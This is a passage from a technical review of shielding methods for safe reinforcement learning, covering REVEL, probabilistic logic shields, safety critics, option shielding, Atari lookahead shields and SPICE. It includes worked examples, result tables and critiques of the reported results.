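| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 | 19,492 | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 | 12,793 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 935 | 25,514 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 | 27,818 | 86.5% |
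| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 | 21,661 | 83.2% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 | 113 | 8.0% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 | 56 | 4.9% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 | 15,892 | 78.5% |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety rule in eight of the ten tasks. Neither was consistently safer. CPO had far fewer violations than DDPG in car racing but about a hundred times as many on the pendulum, where the rule limits how fast it may swing.

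In most tasks, REVEL lost little reward by staying safe. It matched or beat DDPG in seven of the ten tasks and was only slightly worse in two others. It did better than CPO in four tasks and slightly worse in two. It also beat the fixed shield in four, by a wide margin on the noisy road and the mountain car. In the cruise-control task, which comes from Fulton and Platzer, the car must follow another as closely as possible. The agent with the fixed shield slowed down first, while DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed. REVEL closed the gap faster than the fixed shield allowed and braked later than the shielded agent without crashing.

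The main drawback is computing time. Shield updates took 87% of the training time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control tasks, where the safety rules are simple. Each run computed five new shields. On the two-dimensional noisy road, this took about seven hours in total, while all the network updates took 16 minutes.

The guarantee in these experiments was also weaker than that of a true invariant. It ensured only that the policy could not violate the rule within a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. That is enough for training if the number is at least the episode length (100 or 200 steps in these tasks), but it would not protect a robot that runs indefinitely.

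REVEL also requires considerable modelling effort. Anderson and colleagues built a worst-case model by hand for each task, using the physics of the environment. The verifier requires the model to be linear in each region, so they replaced curved functions with straight upper and lower bounds. For example, when θ is between 0 and π/2 radians, sin θ lies between 2θ/π and θ. Loose bounds make the model predict outcomes that cannot happen, but tightening them requires more regions. The model also stays fixed during training, which Anderson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

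### Changing rules and uncertain models

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each discovery changes the safety specification. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that sees only a small square around itself. Their coarsest grid divides this square into 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Computing a separate shield for every combination of obstacles would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games in advance.

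Their method instead computes one shield for each cell in advance, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. At run time, it takes the shields for the cells that do contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave no action at all, because the robot may be able to avoid each of two obstacles separately but not both, as with Fraichard's two closing plates. The method therefore removes such dead ends, and any states that lead to them, by the same repeated elimination that solves the original game. This elimination involves fewer actions than a computation from scratch, and it was up to five times faster in tests.

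The shield treats everything outside the visible square as blocked, since there may be obstacles that the robot cannot yet see. If a new view leaves the robot without a safe action, it keeps using the previous shield, whose invariant still holds as long as the obstacles do not move. The robots never collided in 70 random navigation problems, but they sometimes got stuck. Each shield update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. The robot's model uses time steps of 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would not keep up with a real robot.

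Feng and colleagues address uncertainty about the environment. In one version of their train example, a command to accelerate at *u* produces an actual acceleration of θ*u* + *c*, where θ and *c* are unknown. The monitor uses the weakest braking consistent with the train's measurements so far. Suppose full braking should slow the train by 1 m/s², but the measurements show only that θ is at least 0.8 and *c* is at most 0.1 m/s². The weakest possible braking is then 0.7 m/s², so the monitor must allow 286 metres for the train to stop from 20 m/s. If further measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the bound on *c* to 0.02 m/s², the distance falls to 215 metres.

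The expert proves the invariant once for all possible bounds, so the proof still holds when the train learns better bounds. Better bounds must never shrink the invariant, since otherwise a measurement could turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Because measurements are noisy, the guarantee allows a small probability of failure, which the designer sets in advance.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in five settings with trains, an aircraft and a robot. Agents without a shield crashed 94 to 987 times on average during training, while those with a shield never crashed. In four of the settings, a shield that could not learn from measurements reduced the final reward by 33% to 42%. The adaptive shield, which could, recovered 54% to 95% of that loss. In the fifth setting, a robot had to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it did not know. The non-adaptive shield never learned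 where the bridge was, so it prevented the robot from learning to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk along the bank with its lamp on until it saw the bridge.

Shielding added at most 15% to the training time in these tests, far less than in most of REVEL's tests. This is largely because experts write the model and complete its proof before training, whereas REVEL searches for new controllers and proofs during training.

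A shield's assumptions may also be false. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that lists its assumptions about the environment and checks for violations. When it finds one, it revises the specification using inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, and computes a new shield. If necessary, it also changes what the shield guarantees, so a repaired shield may enforce a different rule from the one the designer wrote.

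Other work tries to make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the main obstacle as a lack of accessible software that connects shield synthesis with standard learning tools. Their library, TempestPy, computes shields and adds them to environments that use Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. The user still has to supply a model of the environment.

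Instead of using a model, Politowicz and colleagues have the user list unsafe actions for various kinds of state, and the shield blocks those actions. The list need not cover every state, because the agent learns to avoid similar actions elsewhere. Until then, the shield protects it only in the states the list covers. To protect the car at *d* = 5 and *v* = 3, the user would have to know that coasting there leads to a crash three steps later.

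## Probabilistic logic shields and their extension to longer horizons

A shield based on an invariant either allows an action or blocks it, so it needs definite information about the agent's state. A camera may provide only a probability, such as an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. Yang and colleagues designed the probabilistic logic shield to work with such probabilities. It calculates how likely each action is to be safe and shifts the policy towards the safer ones. The designer has to model only the rules that make an action dangerous, not the whole environment.

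### Reweighting a policy

The shield is a program in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' driving example, a neural network takes an image of the road and estimates the probability of an obstacle in front (0.8), on the left (0.2) and on the right (0.5). A second network, the policy, outputs a probability for each action, such as 0.5 for accelerating. The designer writes the rules, for example that accelerating towards an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9, and that an action is safe if it causes no crash.

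From these inputs, the program derives P(safe | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* is safe in state *s*. Accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so its safety is 0.28. The shield then multiplies each action's probability by its safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(*a* | *s*) = P(safe | *s*, *a*) · π(*a* | *s*) / P_π(safe | *s*).

The denominator is the sum of P(safe | *s*, *a*) · π(*a* | *s*) over all actions, which is the chance that the original policy acts safely. The table shows the calculation for the example, assuming that steering into an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking and doing nothing never do.

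| Action | Original probability | Safety | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The chance of acting safely rises from 0.52 to 0.68. Accelerating is the most dangerous action, yet it is still the most likely one.

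Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes the next step more dangerous. If *X* is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, the average safety is E[*X*] before reweighting and E[*X*²]/E[*X*] afterwards. The difference is Var(*X*)/E[*X*], which cannot be negative. But the increase is small when the policy strongly favours one action, because *X* then hardly varies. If the network gave accelerating a probability of 99% and braking 1%, the shield would lower the probability of accelerating only to 96.5%.

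The shield removes an action only if its probability of being safe is exactly zero. Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from MiniHack, a toolkit for building small dungeon games. The policy would step right 70% of the time, although the sensors report a 90% chance of lava there. After reweighting, the agent still steps right 19% of the time, and its overall chance of stepping into lava falls from 64% to 20%. In the games they ran, the sensors were perfect, so the shield could block such moves completely.

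The proof also does not cover later steps. Suppose action A has a 10% risk of a crash now and none later, while action B is safe now but makes a crash certain afterwards. A policy that picks each action half the time survives with probability 0.45. A one-step shield makes B more likely because B is safer for the next step, and this lowers the chance of survival to 0.43.

### Training through the shield

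With a rejecting shield, the learning algorithm often updates the network as if the network alone had chosen the actions, even though the shield filtered them. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can lead to a suboptimal policy even if the shield's information is perfect. Their reweighting formula avoids the problem because it is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network would change the final, shielded probabilities and improve those directly. Yang and colleagues prove that training then converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect.

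With imperfect information, some unsafe actions get past the shield, and training reinforces those that earn high rewards. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | *s*), multiplied by a weight α. The loss is zero when the shielded policy is certain to act safely. In the driving example it is 0.39, and reducing it trains the network itself to accelerate less. Because the program rates every available action, the network also learns about dangerous actions that the agent never takes.

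The weight α needs tuning, and values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best. On the harder of two racing tracks, the agent with α = 5 collected less than a third of the reward it earned with α = 0.5, and its violation score rose from 0.17 to 0.77.

### Fires, ghosts and grass

Yang and colleagues tested the shield in three environments, each with an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid without stepping into fires. Pacman adds moving ghosts. In Car Racing, the car has to follow a track without driving onto the grass. They compared an agent using the probabilistic shield with one that had no shield and one that had a rejecting shield. The rejecting shield was based on the system of Hunt and colleagues and used the same sensors and rules as the probabilistic shield. All agents learned with PPO for 600,000 steps.

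The noisy sensors were neural networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on 2,000 to 3,000 images per environment, with an accuracy above 99%. The rejecting shield requires yes-or-no inputs, so it rounded the networks' outputs, treating a 40% chance of fire, for example, as no fire.

The table gives the violations over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Environment | No shield | Rejecting, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors | Rejecting, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors |
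|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, slippery floor | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, winding track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

With perfect sensors, the agent with the probabilistic shield committed 57% fewer violations on average than the unshielded agent, and 41% fewer than the agent with the rejecting shield. (Yang and colleagues report smaller reductions, 50.2% and 25.7%, which do not match their own table.) It earned about as much reward as the unshielded agent and slightly more than the agent with the rejecting shield. It was still far from safe, since a score of 0.65 in Pacman with one ghost means about 4,500 violations.

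Both shields were almost perfect in the basic version of Stars, where a one-step rule is enough because the fires stay still and every move succeeds. On the slippery floor, the agent moves sideways by mistake 10% of the time, and both shields failed often, presumably because their rules do not account for slipping.

The rejecting shield did worst in Car Racing, where, even with perfect sensors, it led to more violations than using no shield. Yang and colleagues report an 18% increase, which is an absolute difference on the 0-to-1 scale; the relative increase is 31%. The sensors detect grass in front of the car and on either side, but not the car's speed or grip. The rules are equally simple. For example, if there is grass on the left but not on the right, the car may not steer left or accelerate. A car already going too fast to take the next bend does not break this rule. Yang and colleagues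 argue that an agent with such incomplete sensors has to take slightly unsafe actions to learn, which the rejecting shield prevents.

The probabilistic shield's advantage probably comes more from its training method than from its handling of uncertainty, since the advantage was just as large with perfect sensors as with noisy ones. When Yang and colleagues removed the safety loss and kept the reweighting, the violation score on the smooth track with perfect sensors rose from 0.21 to 0.58, almost as high as without a shield. With the safety loss alone, it was 0.14.

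Debot and colleagues have since written software that lets users define a shield for a new game with a short rule file and a function that reads the sensors. Users can also change the rules after training without retraining the agent. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2025) extends the shields to environments with several independent agents.

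### The cost of looking further ahead

A probabilistic logic shield can look several steps ahead if its rules describe how things move. In Pacman, the rules assume that a ghost can move to any neighbouring cell at each step. They also assume that the agent takes one action and then stands still. This keeps the program small, but it can make an action look dangerous when the agent could step aside later.

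Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the horizon in Pacman with one ghost:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time to compile (s) | Time per evaluation (s) | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | not given | not given |

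Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by 30% and slightly increased the reward. Most of the improvement came from the second step.

The amount of computation grows because the shield needs a sensor for every cell from which a ghost could arrive in time. There are 2*N*(*N* + 1) cells within *N* moves of the agent. Each may or may not contain a ghost, so four sensors have 16 possible combinations of readings, 12 have 4,096, 24 have about 17 million and 40 have about a trillion. ProbLog compiles the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications that shares work between similar combinations instead of going through them one by one. The circuit is much smaller than the list of combinations, but its size still generally grows exponentially with the number of facts and rules.

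Compilation happens only once, but the shield has to evaluate the circuit every time the agent acts, which takes time proportional to the circuit's size. At 27 seconds per step, 600,000 training steps would take 190 days.

### Learning the risk from experience

Another way to account for later steps is to learn a safety critic, a function that estimates the probability or cost of future violations after an action. It needs no environment model and only one evaluation per action, however far away the danger is.

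Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a method called SQRL that trains such a critic. For an unsafe state, the critic's target value is 1. For any other state, it is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = γ · E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the agent's next action and γ is a discount factor. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the left-hand side towards the right-hand side. A robot's fall first raises the estimate for the action just before it, then for the action before that, and so on. The agent may take only actions whose estimated risk is at most a threshold ε. If there are none, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

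The discount limits how far ahead the critic can detect danger, because a fall that is certain to happen in *k* steps has a value of only γ^*k*. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, for example, SQRL blocks an action that makes a fall certain within 28 steps, but allows it if the fall comes at step 29.

The estimate also depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. A cautious action looks dangerous if the data come from an agent that usually does something reckless next. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from an agent whose actions the critic already restricts.

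A critic has to learn from failures, so Srinivasan and colleagues first train it where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or at low speed. The agent then learns a harder task with the critic in place. They tested this in simulation. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s, a third as often as a robot without the critic. In a navigation task with lava pits, the agent fell into the lava 1% of the time. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method tested, but an unrestricted agent became better at turning it.

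Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the risk below ε throughout training on the new task, but they need four assumptions:

1. The critic's estimates are exact.
2. Its training data cover every state and action that occurs in the new task.
3. Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε. This excludes a rare gust of wind, for example.
4. Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

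In a deterministic environment, the fourth assumption means that every safe state is recoverable, so a one-step rule would be enough. The assumption rules out the car one unit from a wall at speed 4, which has not crashed yet but will crash whatever action it takes. The proof therefore does not cover the danger that makes a longer horizon necessary. The experiments do not rely on these assumptions, so they are better evidence for the method than the proof.

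In practice, a critic's estimates are never exact. Overestimating a risk makes the agent miss an opportunity, but underestimating it is worse because the agent takes the risky action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to similar ones. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic to overestimate risk. This gives a provable upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure at every stage of training, but the policy improves more slowly. Other methods train the critic inside a learned simulator, which avoids real accidents but adds the simulator's errors.

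### Shielding a whole option

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari and colleagues combine a safety critic with a probabilistic logic shield. Their agent chooses between options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Each option has its own policy for the individual steps and a probability β(*s*) of ending when the agent reaches state *s*. The shield, called POS, estimates the chance that the agent will complete an option without a violation.

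A one-step logic shield already gives the safety of each step. POS multiplies these values along the option's path and averages over all the paths that the option might take:

P(safe | *s*, *o*) = E[P(safe | *s*₀, *a*₀) · P(safe | *s*₁, *a*₁) · … · P(safe | *s*_{T−1}, *a*_{T−1})],

where *o* is the option and *T* is the number of steps it lasts. An option of 20 steps, each 99% safe, is 82% safe overall. POS then reweights the options in the same way as Yang and colleagues reweight single actions.

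Calculating this average directly would require an environment model, but it also has a recursive form:

P(safe | *s*, *o*) = E[P(safe | *s*, *a*) · (β(*s*′) + (1 − β(*s*′)) · P(safe | *s*′, *o*))].

The safety of an option is the safety of its next step multiplied by the safety of the rest of the option, if it continues. Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The critic learns the solution from experience, as in SQRL. After each step, it computes the product using the state that actually followed, instead of an average over possible next states, and moves its estimate towards the result.

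In its simplest form, the critic is a table in which each new value replaces the old one. Suppose that it starts with a safety estimate of 0.5 everywhere and that a pedestrian stands three cells up the road. The first drive up the road sets the value of the cell next to the pedestrian to 0. The second drive does the same for the cell before it, and the third for the cell where the option started. The shield then blocks the option from the start, when the danger is still three steps away. Unlike SQRL's critic, this one uses no discount, so an option that is certain to end in a violation gets a safety value of 0, however long it is.

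The estimate for an option does not depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can learn from data that any such agent has collected before or during training.

### Two city maps

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earns a reward only when it reaches its goal. Half of the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The Large Map has 43 × 43 cells and includes a military zone that the agent must never enter. The Stochastic Map has 23 × 23 cells and simulates inertia by giving the agent a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose.

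The agent has four options, one for each compass direction, and each takes it to the next junction. The safety rules depend only on the contents of the four adjacent cells. An action is unsafe if it takes the agent into a cell with a pedestrian or into the military zone.

The table compares POS with five other methods, all based on PPO, over 500,000 steps. The percentages show how many fewer violations POS had than each method, and a dash means Ascari and colleagues give no percentage.

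| Method | Solved the Large Map? | Large Map, POS learning online | Stochastic Map, POS learning online | Stochastic Map, POS pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, no shield | No | – | – | – |
| Single steps, one-step logic shield | No | – | 75% | 98% |
| Options, no shield | Yes | 87% | – | – |
| Options, penalty for violations | No | – | 79% | 99% |
| Options, Lagrangian cost limit | Yes | 83% | 80% | 99% |

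POS solved both maps, and on the Large Map its pretrained version had almost no violations. All the methods found a nearly optimal route on the Stochastic Map. The methods that failed on the Large Map also had few violations there, but they were of little use because they never learned to reach the goal.

In Ascari and colleagues' tuning runs, the Lagrangian agent had 773 violations on the Large Map and 77 on the Stochastic Map. Together with the percentages, these counts suggest that POS had roughly 130 and 15 when it learned online. An agent that learned this way in a real city would still hit many pedestrians before the critic became reliable.

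POS also required little computation. On the Large Map, its online version took 156 seconds to run 100,000 steps on a laptop, compared with 100 seconds for plain PPO and 182 seconds for the one-step shield. On the Stochastic Map, POS was slower than the one-step shield, at 193 seconds against 126. Both methods were far faster than a four-step logic shield, which took 27 seconds per step.

### How much of the improvement comes from the longer horizon?

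In this comparison, POS differs from the one-step shield in two ways. It estimates safety over a longer horizon, and its agent chooses between options instead of single moves. Options make the task much easier. The successful Lagrangian agent earned a reward of 0.6 on the Large Map, which corresponds to a route of about 100 steps. An agent that picks every step at random will almost never complete such a route, but one that drives from junction to junction needs far fewer correct decisions.

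The agent with options but no shield is a cleaner comparison because it differs from POS only in the shield. POS had 87% fewer violations, so the learned estimate clearly helps. It is unknown how much of this reduction a simpler estimate would have achieved, because Ascari and colleagues did not test an agent that chooses between options but checks only the first step of each, or a logic shield that looks two steps ahead. A two-step shield might have done well on the Stochastic Map, where an agent that moves up to the cell next to a pedestrian has a 30% chance of being carried into the pedestrian at the next step. Two steps are enough to predict this if the rules include inertia.

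The results for the pretrained critic do not cover the pretraining itself. Ascari and colleagues do not say how they collected the pretraining data or whether they counted the violations that occurred in the process. They stopped training the table version when its values no longer changed "across a full pass", which suggests a systematic run through all states and options. In principle, pretraining could avoid many violations, because the rules identify an unsafe step before the agent takes it. The agent could then stop, and the critic could still learn from the warning. But without a count, the online results are the better measure of how safe the whole learning process is.

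Multiplying the step safeties assumes that they are independent once the path is known. The experiments could not test this assumption, because the sensors were perfect and every step was either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. With real sensors, the product can underestimate or overestimate the true safety. Suppose a camera gives a 90% probability that a road is open, and the agent checks it at each of five steps. The product is 0.59, but if all five readings concern the same barrier, the true safety is 0.9. Now suppose a pedestrian is in one of two cells, with equal probability, and the option passes through both. The product is 0.25, but the true safety is 0.

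The designer also has to supply the options, which determine how far ahead the shield looks. POS checks an option only until it ends, so an option can count as perfectly safe even if it leaves the agent in an unrecoverable state. For example, an agent with inertia may reach a junction and slide past it into a pedestrian on the other side. POS includes this risk only in its estimate for the next option, when it is too late to prevent the collision. The critic's inputs also leave out the agent's previous move, although inertia depends on it.

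The options in these tests cannot stop halfway either. This matters in Ascari and colleagues' example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. If the light turns red before the car arrives, an option that always continues to the junction cannot brake. Unless the designer builds braking into the option, the shield could avoid the danger only by rejecting the option at the start, which may be unnecessarily cautious.

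### Neurosymbolic Markov models

*Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) keeps the logical model of the future but requires less computation. It divides a sequence into steps, each of which depends only on the one before. Logical rules describe the parts of each step that the designer understands, such as how the agent moves. A neural network can learn the rest, such as how an enemy behaves.

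The method follows a sample of possible sequences, called particles, instead of calculating the probability of every one. At each step, it uses exact logical reasoning where the number of possibilities is small enough, and sampling elsewhere. It also splits the variables into independent groups to keep each calculation small. As a result, the computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. An earlier neurosymbolic system could not process a single ten-step sequence on a 3 × 3 grid within six hours. On grids of up to 10 × 10 cells, the new method took about a quarter of a second to process a batch of sequences and calculate the training update.

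De Smet and colleagues tested the model on a task close to a shield's. Given an agent's starting position and planned moves, the model had to predict whether an enemy would kill the agent. It learned from ten-step sequences with one enemy on a 10 × 10 grid. On similar sequences, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on deaths and on survivals) was 64%, compared with 76% for a transformer, a standard neural network for sequences. On 20-step sequences with two enemies on a 15 × 15 grid, it reached 77%, while the transformer fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The rules of the game still hold on a larger grid, so they help the model in situations unlike its training data, but 77% is too low for a reliable shield.

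Users can also add constraints after training. In one test, the model generated images of an agent following a list of moves, with a new rule that the agent must not enter the area to its right. Whenever a listed move would have taken the agent into that area, it stayed where it was. This shows that the model's predictions obey the rule, but the test did not include an agent acting in a separate environment, which could behave differently from the model.

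*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning With Sequential Guarantees* (2024), by the same group, outlines how to turn these models into shields. The reweighting formula stays the same, but P(safe | *s*, *a*) becomes the probability of remaining safe until the end of the horizon. In the paper's example, an agent in a dungeon has to lure two monsters away from the exit before running to it, a plan that no one-step check could evaluate.

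The proposal includes no experiments, and its claim that a one-step shield makes a policy safer over any horizon and that the multi-step shield would make it safer still is wrong in general. When the agent must choose between a small immediate risk and a certain later crash, a one-step shield can lower its chance of survival, as the rejecting shield did in Car Racing. The multi-step shield would avoid this error if its model were accurate, but its result would also depend on how the agent's later actions are predicted. If they are predicted from the agent's original, unshielded policy, the shield will overestimate the danger of states from which a more careful agent could still escape.

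Sampling can also miss rare events. If a crash has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the method simply samples 1,000 futures, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the crash.

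## Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A shield can also test an action directly, by working out what could happen over the next *H* steps. This requires only a model or simulator that predicts the next state, not an invariant or logical rules about how each object moves. However, the number of possible futures grows quickly with *H*. The car approaching the wall has three actions at each step, so there are 3^*H* sequences to consider, which is 27 for three steps and 59,049 for ten. A real car making ten decisions a second needs 35 steps to stop from 100 km/h, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ sequences.

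A planner can search every action sequence and keep *H* small, where *H* is the number of steps it looks ahead. It can also treat the future actions as unknowns and solve for them together, or sample a limited number of possible futures.

| Approach | What it checks | What it needs | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Whether some sequence of *H* actions stays safe | A simulator that can return to an earlier state | Up to *n*^*H* sequences for *n* actions |
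| Symbolic calculation | Whether some sequence of *H* actions stays safe for every model error within a bound | A model that is roughly linear near the current state | An optimisation problem with *H* unknown actions |
| Sampling | How often the agent's own policy stays safe for *H* steps | A learned model that can generate futures | *m* × *H* predictions for *m* samples |

### Searching every sequence in an emulator

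Video games suit exhaustive search because software can save the state of a game, try a few moves and go back. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test agents that play Atari games, and then to shield them. Nobody has a model of these games that is simple enough for proofs, but an emulator reproduces the original console, whose whole state is 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers.

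They wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games. Some rules forbid losing a life, which the emulator reports. Others depend on the score or on the colour of certain pixels, such as the bar that shows how hot the gun is in the shooting game Assault. They ran seven trained agents from 30 starting points per game. The games and agents are deterministic, so each agent can play out only one way from each starting point.

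There were 24 rules that all seven agents broke and only 4 that all seven kept. Every agent overheated the gun in Assault, which it could have prevented by briefly not firing. Agents that scored higher also tended to be safer, but training for reward seems to enforce mainly the rules that matter for the score. Three of the four rules that every agent kept must be followed to reach even a tenth of the human reference score.

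The shield first simulates *H* steps under the agent's own policy. If the simulation contains no violation, the agent takes its action, so the shield adds little computing time while the agent behaves safely. If the simulation ends in a violation, the shield returns to earlier states and tries other actions. The agent then takes its highest-ranked action that begins a safe sequence of *H* steps. If no such sequence exists, the agent takes its original action.

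Looking three steps ahead was enough to repair every broken rule that Giacobbe and colleagues had judged simple. In their main tests, they shielded two of the agents, DQN and IQN, by looking five steps ahead. Both then kept every rule whose violation a player can always avoid by acting differently at most ten frames earlier. But DQN still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every play, and IQN broke 21. Shielding raised the agents' scores only slightly on average, which may explain why training for reward had not removed the violations.

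One of the rules for the game Bowling is that the ball must not miss all the pins. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. An Atari controller allows up to 18 actions, so a search over five steps covers at most 1.9 million sequences, but one over 100 steps would cover about 10¹²⁵.

The search also relies on each action having a single outcome. If the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action at random, as in many experiments, the shield has to check every possible outcome of each action. Outside games, an exact simulator that runs faster than the real environment is rarely available.

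### Solving for the actions

If the effects of actions follow a simple formula, a system does not need to try sequences of actions one by one. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) uses this fact in a system called SPICE. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a program adds 1 to *x* and the result must be above 0, the weakest precondition is *x* > −1. In SPICE, the program is a model of the environment that takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. SPICE can therefore work backwards from a rule about future states to a condition on the actions that lead to them.

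In the paper's example, a car must obey a speed limit of 1. Its speed changes according to *v*′ = *v* + 0.1*a* + ε, where *a* is the acceleration and ε is an unknown error between −0.01 and 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9, and the horizon is two steps, so the rule requires *v*₁ ≤ 1 and *v*₂ ≤ 1. SPICE replaces *v*₂ with its formula in terms of *v*₁, then replaces *v*₁ with its formula in terms of the current speed, and assumes the worst error each time. Only the two accelerations remain:

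0.91 + 0.1*a*₀ ≤ 1, so *a*₀ ≤ 0.9

0.92 + 0.1*a*₀ + 0.1*a*₁ ≤ 1, so *a*₀ + *a*₁ ≤ 0.8.

Any pair of accelerations that satisfies both inequalities keeps the car within the limit, whatever the errors turn out to be.

Suppose the neural network proposes *a*₀ = 1. SPICE looks for the allowed pair whose first action is closest to that proposal. If the car can brake, the answer is *a*₀ = 0.9, followed by an *a*₁ of −0.1 or less. (The paper's answer is 0.8, which is correct only if *a*₁ cannot be negative.) Finding this pair means minimising (*a*₀ − 1)² subject to linear inequalities, which is a quadratic programming problem that standard software solves quickly. Extending the horizon from two steps to ten adds eight unknowns and eight inequalities, whereas an exhaustive search with three possible actions per step would go from 9 sequences to 59,049.

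The agent takes only the first action and repeats the calculation at the next step. SPICE is effectively a planner, since it searches an environment model for a sequence of future actions. It chooses the sequence whose first action is closest to the network's proposal, whereas an ordinary planner would choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Reward therefore affects SPICE's choice only through the network's proposal.

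Obstacles make the calculation harder. Suppose a robot must stay out of the upper left part of a room, so it is safe when *x* ≥ 2 or *y* ≤ 1. If it could satisfy either condition at each step, five steps would give 32 combinations. SPICE instead requires the robot to satisfy the same condition throughout the horizon, which leaves two problems to solve. This excludes some safe plans, but the robot can still get around the corner by passing through the area where both conditions hold.

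SPICE learns a model of the environment, so the designer does not have to supply one. It collects ten real episodes with the shield in place, updates the model, trains the network on 70 simulated episodes, and repeats. At each decision, it approximates the model linearly around the current state. The model only has to predict a single step, so it needs less data about failures than a safety critic does. But in the first round there is no model yet, so the agent explores without a shield.

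### How safe SPICE is

Suppose the model's error stays within its bound with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. Anderson and colleagues prove that the agent is then safe after *i* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^*i*, for any *i* up to the horizon. With δ = 1%, the probability is at least 95% after five steps.

The theorem in the main text requires only that the agent start in a safe state, but the proof in the appendix also requires that, at every step, some sequence of actions still satisfies the inequalities. Like the fourth assumption behind SQRL, this excludes the case of the car that has not yet crashed but can no longer stop.

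The experiments used the ten tasks on which the same group had tested REVEL. They compared SPICE with CPO and with a version of SPICE that replaced the symbolic shield with a safety critic similar to that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. The table gives the number of violations during training.

| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
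| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

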